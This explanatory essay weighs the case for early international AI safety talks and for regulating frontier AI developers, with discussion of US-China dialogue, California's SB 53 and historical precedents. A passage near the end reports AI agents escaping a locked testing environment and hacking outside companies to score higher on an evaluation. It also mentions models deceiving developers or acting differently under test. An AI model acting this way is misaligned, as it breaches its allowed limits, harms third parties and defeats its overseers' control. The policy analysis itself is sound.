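# Why an international AI safety dialogue was thought urgent, and whether AI firms can regulate themselves

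## The two questions and how they arose

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering medical questions. A few companies build these models. Since 2023, governments, scientists and the companies have disagreed about whether countries should start discussing the dangers before a serious accident forces them to, and whether the companies can keep their products safe without laws that require it.

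Definitions of a frontier model differ. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, written for the meeting it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, defined it as a model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) based their definition on danger instead, covering highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because a developer has to test a model before anyone knows whether it is dangerous, and a definition that required proof of danger would apply too late.

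They admitted that this was too loose for a statute. California's *SB 53* (2025) instead defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The amount of computation is easier to measure than capability, but it is only a proxy, since better data or a better algorithm can also produce a leading model. The act therefore requires a yearly review of its definitions.

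Few companies build frontier models because doing so is expensive. In their summary of *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected a frontier model to require scarce talent and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Using a finished model is far easier than training one, so many more people can misuse a frontier model than can build one.

AI is already used around the world, though unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by the end of 2025. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use gives a country little protection, because pathogens and malicious software can cross its borders whether or not its people use AI.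 Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* calls it unfair that people in the Global South, who are among those most exposed to harm from AI, have had the least influence over the rules.

### The dangers under discussion

Four kinds of risk come up again and again.

- **Biological misuse.** A model could give someone without expert training the help they need to make a biological weapon, and Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models can already guide a motivated user.
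- **Cyberattack.** Models can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, and criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations.
- **Loss of control.** AI systems could come to act outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to get it back.
- **AI that speeds up AI research.** If AI systems do the work of improving AI, progress could accelerate sharply and leave less time to find and fix the other dangers.

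### The two questions, and an imagined case

The first question is whether countries should begin talking now about the dangers of frontier AI. The second is who should set and enforce the safety rules for the companies that develop it. Different parties may do each. For example, a state may enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself.

Suppose a company is one week from the announced launch of a new model. In a last round of tests, its staff discover that the model can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen. Nobody has been harmed. The company can launch as planned, add safeguards and launch, delay, or abandon the model.

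Something close to this has happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The developers made that choice themselves. In the imagined case, the arrangements in force determine who makes the choice and who outside the company learns of the finding.

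### Dialogue, negotiation and treaty

An international dialogue is a set of organised talks between countries that does not itself create binding duties. The participants exchange views, compare methods and may publish a summary. In a negotiation, governments bargain over a text that each will have to support. A treaty is such a text once states have accepted it as legally binding. Diplomats call official talks between governments "track one" and unofficial talks between scientists or former officials, who cannot commit a government, "track two".

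The United Nations has formally kept discussion of AI governance separate from negotiation. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments and others discuss cooperation and share what has worked. It does not cover military AI. The two co-chairs write a summary, but governments do not negotiate its wording, which, as Global Partners Digital observes, reduces its political weight. The first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, ended with such a summary, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports. For the second meeting, in 2027, the Assembly also asked the co-chairs to hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about priorities. That is closer to negotiation, though still a long way from a treaty.

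The United States and China agreed to new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. After a second summit, in Washington in September, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" and a separate communication channel for AI incidents. Such a channel lets one government quickly warn another and doesn't need a treaty. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the Washington summit closed without a formal AI agreement.

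If the two countries have only a dialogue, the company with the pathogen finding decides whether to launch and need not tell any foreign government. The dialogue could still have helped earlier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), expected the two sides to exchange best practice on testing models before release, and a tester in one country might learn from the other what to look for.

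With an incident channel, Washington could warn Beijing, but only if it knew of the finding and regarded a test result with no victims as an incident. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described the proposed system as one for AI incidents that threaten national security, which might or might not include such a result. Public statements still did not specify in mid-November who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

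A negotiation would change nothing for the company that week, though diplomats might be arguing over this sort of case. A treaty, however, could require each government to report such findings to the others, or to stop the launch until the developer had fixed the problem. These requirements would normally apply to the company through its own country's law.

### Who sets the rules for a developer

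An unregulated market has no safety rules specific to AI. Companies are restrained only by customers, competitors and general law, such as a lawsuit after someone is harmed. A company's managers decide whether to launch an AI system as they would any other product, and they do not have to tell anyone.

Self-governance means that firms set and enforce their own safety rules, alone or through an industry body, without being legally required to. Unlike a firm guided only by the market, a self-governing firm writes down what it will do before it knows what it will have to give up to comply. Firms usually do this in a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the firm tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A firm can also make a voluntary commitment, a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it, as leading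 developers did to the White House in 2023.

In the imagined case, the framework might forbid launch until certain safeguards are in place. The company's own executives apply that rule. Only the people named in the framework, perhaps the board or an outside tester under contract, hear of the finding. The executives could also rewrite the framework that same week.

Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. Some of them worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft, so this was partly an industry view. The summary described suspicion of industry involvement as healthy.

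Under supervised self-regulation, the state sets standards and gives industry bodies or private verifiers the power to inspect firms. A company would have to show its test results to the verifier, which could withhold approval until the company's safeguards met the standard. A public authority would oversee the verifiers and could remove any that approved everything.

Statutory regulation consists of duties that legislation sets and a public authority or a court enforces. The strongest version that Anderljung and colleagues considered is a licence, under which the regulator sees a model's test results and decides whether it can be released. A law can also require much less, as California's does.

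California's act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time of launch, the developer must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The public would learn something about the pathogen finding on launch day, except for whatever the company redacted for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety.

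The state might hear nothing before then. The act requires a report within 15 days of a "critical safety incident", and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it limits critical incidents to events in which harm has occurred and cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. These deadlines therefore don't apply to a dangerous capability that is found in testing and has hurt nobody.

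The company also still decides whether to launch. In an analysis of an earlier draft, the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standard for developers' safety plans and only required developers to explain what they do. Unlike under self-governance, however, the company would break the law if it ignored its own published framework or misled the public about following it.

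### How the questions are linked

Suppose the company delays its launch by a month, and a rival with a similar model launches on time and takes some of its customers. If the rival never tested for the capability, the public is exposed to the danger anyway, and the careful company has lost customers without preventing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of risk management. Within one country, a legislature can deal with this by imposing the same rules on both companies.

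No such legislature exists between countries. A government that makes its own developers wait may lose ground to one that does not, and this worry already shapes policy. In September 2026 President Donald Trump agreed to the alert system with President Xi Jinping, but The Straits Times reported that he was unwilling to put further restraints on AI for fear of losing the American lead. Two months later Bessent argued that American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Fear of a foreign rival thus becomes a reason not to regulate at home, and talks with that rival are one way to reduce the fear.

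An alert line between Washington and Beijing also depends on domestic reporting rules. A government can pass on only the warnings it receives, so the line is of little use if developers on either side have no duty to tell their own government what they find. For the pathogen finding to travel from a Californian company to Beijing through official reports, the company would have to tell the state, the state would have to forward the report to Washington (which the act permits but does not require), and Washington would have to use the line. The California act does not require even the first step, because the company has no incident to report.

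The two questions are less closely linked than they may seem, though. A company well ahead of its rivals can accept a month's delay without losing its lead. Countries can also agree on points where neither gives up an advantage. In Shenzhen in November 2026, for example, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, and Bessent said competition had no bearing on that agreement. People also answer the two questions separately. The Trump administration pursued talks with China while resisting new guardrails at home, and California passed its law without waiting for any other country.

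### Outline of events, 2023 to 2026

The main events of 2023 were the White House commitments in July and the Bletchley Park summit in November. In 2024, the Seoul summit and the US-China talks in Geneva took place in May, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August. In 2025, the Paris summit took place in February, the UN adopted its resolution on the Global Dialogue in August, and California enacted SB 53 in September. The main events of 2026 were the India AI Impact Summit in February, the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May, the first UN Global Dialogue in July, and the Trump-Xi meetings in Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

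## The argument for starting international talks before an accident

The case for talking early is a composite. Politicians, scientists and AI company staff have supplied parts of it since 2023, and one part is much older than frontier AI. Put together, it has five premises:

1. The dangers of frontier AI cross borders, so no country can protect itself alone.
2. Countries lack a shared understanding of the dangers, and cannot deal with them together until they have one.
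3. AI advances faster than governments and international bodies respond.
4. A technology is easier to shape before people and businesses depend on it.
5. If countries do not talk first, a serious accident will set the terms when they finally do.

The conclusion is that countries should start talking now, even though they don't yet know what rules they want. This depends on one further assumption, that non-binding talks can change what governments and companies do. Someone who doubts that could accept all five premises and still think the talks would be a waste of time.

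### Dangers that cross borders

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued in *Starkest warnings about AI have come from those building it*, an article for the week of the Bletchley summit, that no country can make AI safe on its own. The reason is partly technical. Training a frontier model takes a giant data centre. But once thieves steal a model, or a company releases one for anybody to download, consumer hardware may be enough to retrain it for cyberattacks or for making pathogens, according to *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. A strict law in one country therefore gives little protection against a model stolen in another.

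Scientists from China and the West reached a similar view in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The 19 signatories of the joint statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), wanted an international process for coordinating work on advanced AI. They said the leading AI nations had a special responsibility to "rein in reckless competition".

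This is also why Sunak invited China to Bletchley, a decision some people criticised. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit, defended it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that leaving China out would not have slowed Chinese AI.

However, international talks do not necessarily have to come first just because the dangers cross borders. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that it may be better to begin with American regulation and widen it later. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation, and they might also steal American models and algorithms. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. On this view,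 the United States could reduce a cross-border danger without other countries' consent.

The proposal was tentative, and it works only while American models are ahead. The American government must also be willing to slow its own companies, which is more likely if talks have eased its fear of losing the lead to China. So even someone who wants domestic rules first has a reason to want talks at the same time.

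### Agreeing on what the dangers are

Sunak and Matt Clifford, his representative for the summit, both gave the lack of a shared understanding as a reason for holding it. Clifford wrote in PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* that countries had no common view of the risks of frontier AI or of what to do about them. He expected the summit only to "begin a conversation" that would shape the agenda for years. Sunak proposed that governments agree the first international statement on AI risks and nominate an expert panel to report on the state of the science. To start the discussion, the British government published its own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by its intelligence community, which Sunak called a highly unusual step.

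A common view is most obviously useful when something goes wrong. Suppose American testers tell their Chinese counterparts that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Officials in Beijing can treat this as a warning if both sides already accept that kind of test as a sign of danger. Otherwise, they may suspect a pretext for restricting Chinese models and do nothing about the pathogen.

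But the disagreement is among experts as well as between countries. Martin found three camps at Bletchley. Some, such as Russell, saw a looming threat to human existence. Others, including Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, took a fairly benign view of the downsides. Martin placed himself in a third camp, the "securo-pragmatists", who think AI poses a series of separate and manageable problems. Diplomats cannot report a scientific consensus that their own scientists have not reached. They can still agree on narrower things, such as which tests are worth running, and leave the larger argument open.

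Sunak conceded that losing human control of AI was an unlikely and extreme case, and that some experts think it will never happen, but he argued that it would be serious enough to justify acting anyway. For example, suppose that talks cost governments $100 million a year and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The talks would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 0.01 percentage points.

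Nobody knows whether talks achieve even that, and the same calculation would justify almost any precaution if the imagined loss were large enough. The reasoning is reasonable here mainly because talks cost little, and it would be a much weaker defence of an expensive law. The safeguards that developers added in 2025 against biological misuse suggest that some of the risks have become less speculative since 2023, but human extinction through loss of control is still a forecast.

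A different complaint is that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Martin had seen this happen in his own field. Governments spent years worrying, in good faith, about a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that criminals and hostile states were using every day to steal data and disrupt public services. He feared the same would happen with AI, but he still thought Bletchley was a good idea.

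An agenda can include both kinds of harm. The Future of Life Institute, which is mostly concerned with catastrophe, suggested that the summit hear about two government scandals, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, as examples of the harm even simple algorithms can do. But a country can largely fix such problems by itself, and Australia did not need China's cooperation to end Robodebt. The complaint is therefore stronger against how ministers divide their time and money at home than against using international meetings for dangers that no country can handle alone.

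### How far AI moves during a negotiation

At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI was moving faster than the world's institutions could respond. According to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026), he described an experiment on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent". Clifford had illustrated the speed in 2023 with GPT-4, which took 100 million times more computing power to create than a record-setting image recognition model from a decade earlier. He added that nobody, including the companies building it, knew what the next generation would be able to do.

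A more recent measurement can be used to compare the pace of AI progress with that of diplomacy. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. Its staff fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need, and the model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours.

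If governments took two years to negotiate an AI treaty and the trend of doubling every 3.6 months held, the length of tasks the best models can complete would double about 6.7 times before anyone signed. That is roughly a hundredfold increase, from 27 hours to about 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work for one person.

The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, and small changes to it compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But even a 10% error in the 3.6 months would change the hundredfold increase to between 67-fold and 170-fold. In January, one of the method's creators described for METR (2026) a slower long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months, which would bring an increase of only 11 to 16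 times in two years. Growth could also speed up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI is helping with the research.

A model that can do tasks a hundred times longer is not necessarily a hundred times better. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the AI systems as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. The METR researcher put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, and thought it was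 "fraught" to speculate about horizons of months or years. The test tasks are self-contained, whereas people on projects that long usually have to work with others.

Real work is messier still. One task in METR's November tests was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon for September was 26.7 hours, but his comparison implies a real figure of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly than extrapolated. Anthropic had not published comparable data, so his findings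 may not apply to every leading company.

How dangerous a model is depends on what it knows, what its safeguards block, who can use it and what tools they connect to it. Task length is not a measure of danger, so the hundredfold figure does not mean a hundredfold rise in risk. A model might write software for a month and harm nobody, while another could give a dangerous answer about a pathogen in a few seconds.

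The comparison with diplomacy still holds if the figure is inexact. Even at the slowest of these rates, models at the end of the negotiation could do tasks about ten times as long as those the delegates had in mind at the start. A treaty that named particular capabilities might be out of date by the time it was signed. This is a reason not only to start early but also to meet regularly, so that officials can update their understanding of the technology as it changes.

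Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would dispute the premise. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Better models arrive quickly, but companies need time to find uses for them, reorganise work around them and satisfy regulators and insurers. They answered the objection that people had taken up chatbots faster than earlier technologies by arguing that most users spent only a small part of their working hours on them. If they are right, institutions have longer to respond than a chart of time horizons suggests.

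That is a good argument about jobs and economic change. It is less reassuring about misuse or an escape during testing, because a single group with one capable model could be enough for either to happen, even before the wider economy adopts AI. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed to deal with such dangers by strengthening society's defences, for example in computer security and public health, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They also wanted governments to reduce their uncertainty by collecting better evidence, including reports of AI failures. International talks are one way to share that evidence, so their view of AI is a much stronger argument against panic and hasty controls than against holding talks.

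### Collingridge's dilemma

The idea that technologies become harder to change as they age comes from the British historian of science David Collingridge. In *The social control of technology* (1980), he described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, it is still easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to control it well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that harmful effects become visible only as people build products from the technology, use them widely and fit them into social and economic life. By then, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

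Suppose hospitals adopt an AI system for sorting emergency patients. In the first year, a ministry could demand a different design at little cost, but it doesn't know which design is dangerous. Ten years later, it has thousands of case records and knows exactly what is wrong, but by then hospitals have cut the staff who used to sort patients and bought equipment that works only with that system.

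Genus and Stirling (2018) observed in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on technology often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. Because prediction is so unreliable, Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can reverse or correct later, and finding ways to keep a technology controllable even after it is in wide use. He did not take the dilemma as proof that control is hopeless.

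By that standard, early talks are better than early legislation. If governments spend a meeting on a danger that turns out to be imaginary, they lose some time and travel expenses, and can drop it from the next agenda. A mistaken law is harder to drop because companies organise themselves around it, and those that have already paid to comply may come to support it because it keeps out new competitors. Talks also help with both sides of the dilemma. Officials learn about the technology sooner than they would alone, and they already know whom to contact when they eventually want to act.

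The objection that early rules fix mistakes in place is serious, but it largely does not apply to talks. Early talks can still have a milder form of the problem, because the countries that attend the first meetings choose the topics and the vocabulary. Martin warned that Bletchley risked looking like an Anglo-American discussion, and that governments such as those of Nigeria and Brazil would want a greater say.

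Talking and legislating are less distinct than this suggests. The Ditchley scientists wanted governments to require developers to register models above a certain level of capability, because governments lacked "visibility into emerging risks". A duty to register or report reduces ignorance, just as talks do, and Collingridge's dilemma gives no strong reason to delay it. The dilemma is a much better reason for caution about laws that tell developers how to build or use a model, when legislators cannot yet know which designs are safe. The scientists went some way towards such laws too, since they wanted governments to set "red lines" and to have any system that crossed one shut down immediately.

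The dilemma is also hard to apply to AI for another reason. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) argued that modern science and technology call into question its three assumptions, which concern time, knowledge and power. The assumption about time, that a technology has an early stage and a late one, fits frontier AI badly. Hundreds of millions of people already use it, as they would a mature technology, but new models arrive every few months with abilities that nobody has studied. As a result, governments can be both too early and too late to regulate it.

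Talks can also do harm if they replace action, for example by delaying a law that legislators already know how to write. In *We Need to Talk... About AI Safety* (2024), Maury Shenk, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, wrote that some people regard conversation as a cop-out that suits those who want AI to advance without guardrails while everyone else keeps talking. He replied that determined dialogue builds a consensus among governments, businesses and the public, which can lead to agreements and regulation. His reply is convincing only if those agreements and regulations do follow.

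### The staff statement of July 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI that does AI research, AI company staff argued for preparing early. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by the day after publication. The number later reached 1,386. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and the chief executive of Anthropic. Dawn Song, a computer scientist who had signed the Ditchley Park statement in 2023, signed this one as a vice-president at Meta.

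The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and there were no tools for coordinating a slowdown across frontier AI development. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, without calling for a slowdown now.

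The request follows Collingridge's advice quite closely. The signatories wanted to keep a slowdown possible, without claiming to know when, or whether, it would be right. In a comment alongside the statement, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said the tools had to exist "before we need them". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thought such measures could work only internationally and cautioned that implementing them badly could make things worse.

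People who work at these companies know more than most about where the research is heading. They also have an interest in the outcome, since a coordinated slowdown would keep each company from losing ground to the others. Their warning may still be true, but other countries have good reason to want their own scientists to check it, and that would itself require some international contact.

### Whether accidents set the terms

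Shenk argued for making progress now rather than waiting for serious accidents to drive the discussion. This argument assumes that accidents usually prompt safety rules when nobody has prepared any, and that such rules are worse or come only after too much harm. The history of other technologies gives mixed support to both claims.

Shenk's example of rules that followed accidents is aviation, where widespread fatal crashes in the early years eventually led to strict regulation, and flying became steadily safer. Another case that fits is the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon, which killed 128 people. Two years later, the US Congress created a new federal aviation agency. But governments had not simply waited for crashes. In 1919, when few people had ever flown as passengers, they signed a convention in Paris that covered certificates for aircraft and licences for pilots.

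Aviation also shows that learning from accidents can work well when the harm from each one is limited. Investigators study a crash, regulators change a rule, and later flights are safer. This approach is tolerable because no single crash can kill millions of people. Some AI accidents may be similarly limited, but an engineered pandemic would not be. The case for starting international talks before an accident is much stronger for dangers of that size.

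Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute quoted in its recommendations, pointed out that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 "decimated the global nuclear industry", and said he did not want the same for AI research. Within five months of the disaster, governments had adopted a useful convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident whose effects could cross borders. The accident persuaded them to act, but they could move so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before.

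Shenk's example of a consensus reached without a serious incident is heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of embryos in ways that their descendants would inherit. Shenk acknowledged a couple of exceptions involving China. In December 2015 scientists at an international summit, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted, concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed with such editing at that stage. Three years later, in the best-known exception, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The consensus had not stopped him, but it meant that scientists in China and abroad could condemn the experiment at once, without first having to work out what they thought. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. The comparison makes agreement on AI look easier than it is, because no country gains much of an economic or military lead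 by editing embryos first.

Martin argued that this early conversation never happened for the internet. Its engineers designed it without security in mind, and the public now faces cyberattacks every day as a result. He quoted Vinton Cerf, who co-wrote one of its main protocols, as saying that the designers "did not envision" people deliberately exploiting the network to do harm. Martin saw this as a reason to hold meetings like Bletchley. It also illustrates the early ignorance Collingridge described, because if the designers could not imagine the abuse, a summit in the 1970s might have missed it too. Frontier AI is different because people began warning about misuse early on, and many of them were building it.

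The 1975 meeting at Asilomar, in California, is probably the clearest case of talking before an accident. Biologists had just learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group of leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed that the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them after years of experiments suggested that the fears had been exaggerated. This is close to Collingridge's advice to make cautious, reversible decisions when little is known.

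Safety guidelines were easier to establish at Asilomar than they would be for AI, for two reasons. The participants deliberately left out the hardest political subjects, including biological weapons. Most of the research also depended on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Clifford observed that private companies have dominated AI more than they have any other strategically important technology of the last 200 years. A scientific meeting has much less influence over companies that fund their own research and have products to sell.

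The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for international talks and the hardest to classify. Scientists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. After years of discussion, governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information but set no limits on the chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Formal negotiations on limits began in December 1986 and ended in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established what was causing the hole.

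Governments talked first, then a shock came, and then they agreed within nine months. It is hard to tell how much the talks contributed and how much the shock did. The agreement was also unusually easy to reach, because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes for them. Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few companies, but it has no obvious substitute. Even in a nine-month negotiation, the length of tasks AI can complete would double two and a half times at METR's current rate, an almost sixfold increase.

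The Chernobyl and ozone cases support the modest claim that a shock often determines when governments act, while earlier talks affect how quickly they can agree and on what. The cases in this section are a small, hand-picked sample, and they do not support the strong form of the premise, because governments have also agreed on rules without an accident and have sometimes learned well from accidents.

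AI had a small shock of its own on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paused the company's model training and later said that "we may have to pace" AI development. The staff statement appeared a week after the disclosure, but its signatories asked for tools to pace automated AI research, not for tighter security around tests, which suggests that the break-in alone did not set its terms. In May, two months before the disclosure, the United States and China had already agreed to hold AI talks. Their channel for reporting AI incidents came in September, and it is unclear whether the break-in hastened that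 decision.

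## What talks can do when they bind nobody

The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in 2026 has no penalties and no inspectors. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) noted that it would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them. She compared it to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals took to make their actions easier to interpret, so that neither would start a war by mistake.

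Without enforcement, talks can only change what officials know, what they expect, and whom they can reach quickly. That is sometimes enough to change a decision, and a simple game shows when.

### Shared terms and evidence

The two governments use different names for their dialogue. After the September summit, the Chinese government wrote of a dialogue on AI, while the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they discussed superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, but did not go into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The lack of a shared definition does no harm in a press statement, but it could cause problems later if both sides promised to report "SI incidents" and Washington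 included any serious failure of a commercial model while Beijing included only failures of some future machine.

Meetings are good at settling what words mean. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide for organisers, recommended that experts write glossaries, because some AI safety terms have different shades of meaning in English and Chinese. Subtly wrong translations seem to have already led Americans to misunderstand Chinese AI policy. A shared glossary seems to have helped the United States and China cooperate on nuclear security.

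Experts can also share ways of testing models. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to evaluate the risk of losing control, and on how to test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. This needs less trust than anything else talks can do, because a laboratory that learns of a better test can use it immediately, whatever the other country does.

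### False beliefs about a rival

A government may reject a safety rule because it assumes the other side would never adopt one. If both governments assume this, neither acts, even though both might have been willing. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by technical and policy leaders in the two countries. Experts in both were worried about AI that could escape human control and AI that rapidly improves itself. An American official who believes nobody in China worries about these risks is therefore mistaken. Public statements by experts are weaker evidence of what either country's leaders would do.

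Guest and colleagues describe a case from Peter Jones, who has run many unofficial talks between hostile groups. Each group thought its own side's politics were messy while the other side's were orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing this out. Americans and Chinese could easily make the same mistake about each other's AI politics. Officials in Washington know how often the White House, Congress and the companies disagree, but may imagine Beijing has a single plan.

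Former American officials have made a more self-interested case for talks. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. She also wanted Washington to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This is a good argument to make to people in Washington who see talks as a favour to China. But Chinese officials can read it too, and they will say less if they think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses. More visibility is also not always safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

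### Warnings, and people who answer them

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and breaks into a Chinese hospital network. Investigators trace the attack to servers in the United States. If they have nobody to ask, they must guess whether the American government ordered it. With a message within the hour, they could learn that the attack was an accident and how to block the agent. Bessent said one aim of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026).

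A government behind a deliberate attack would also call it an accident, so a warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything or contains technical details that the victim can check.

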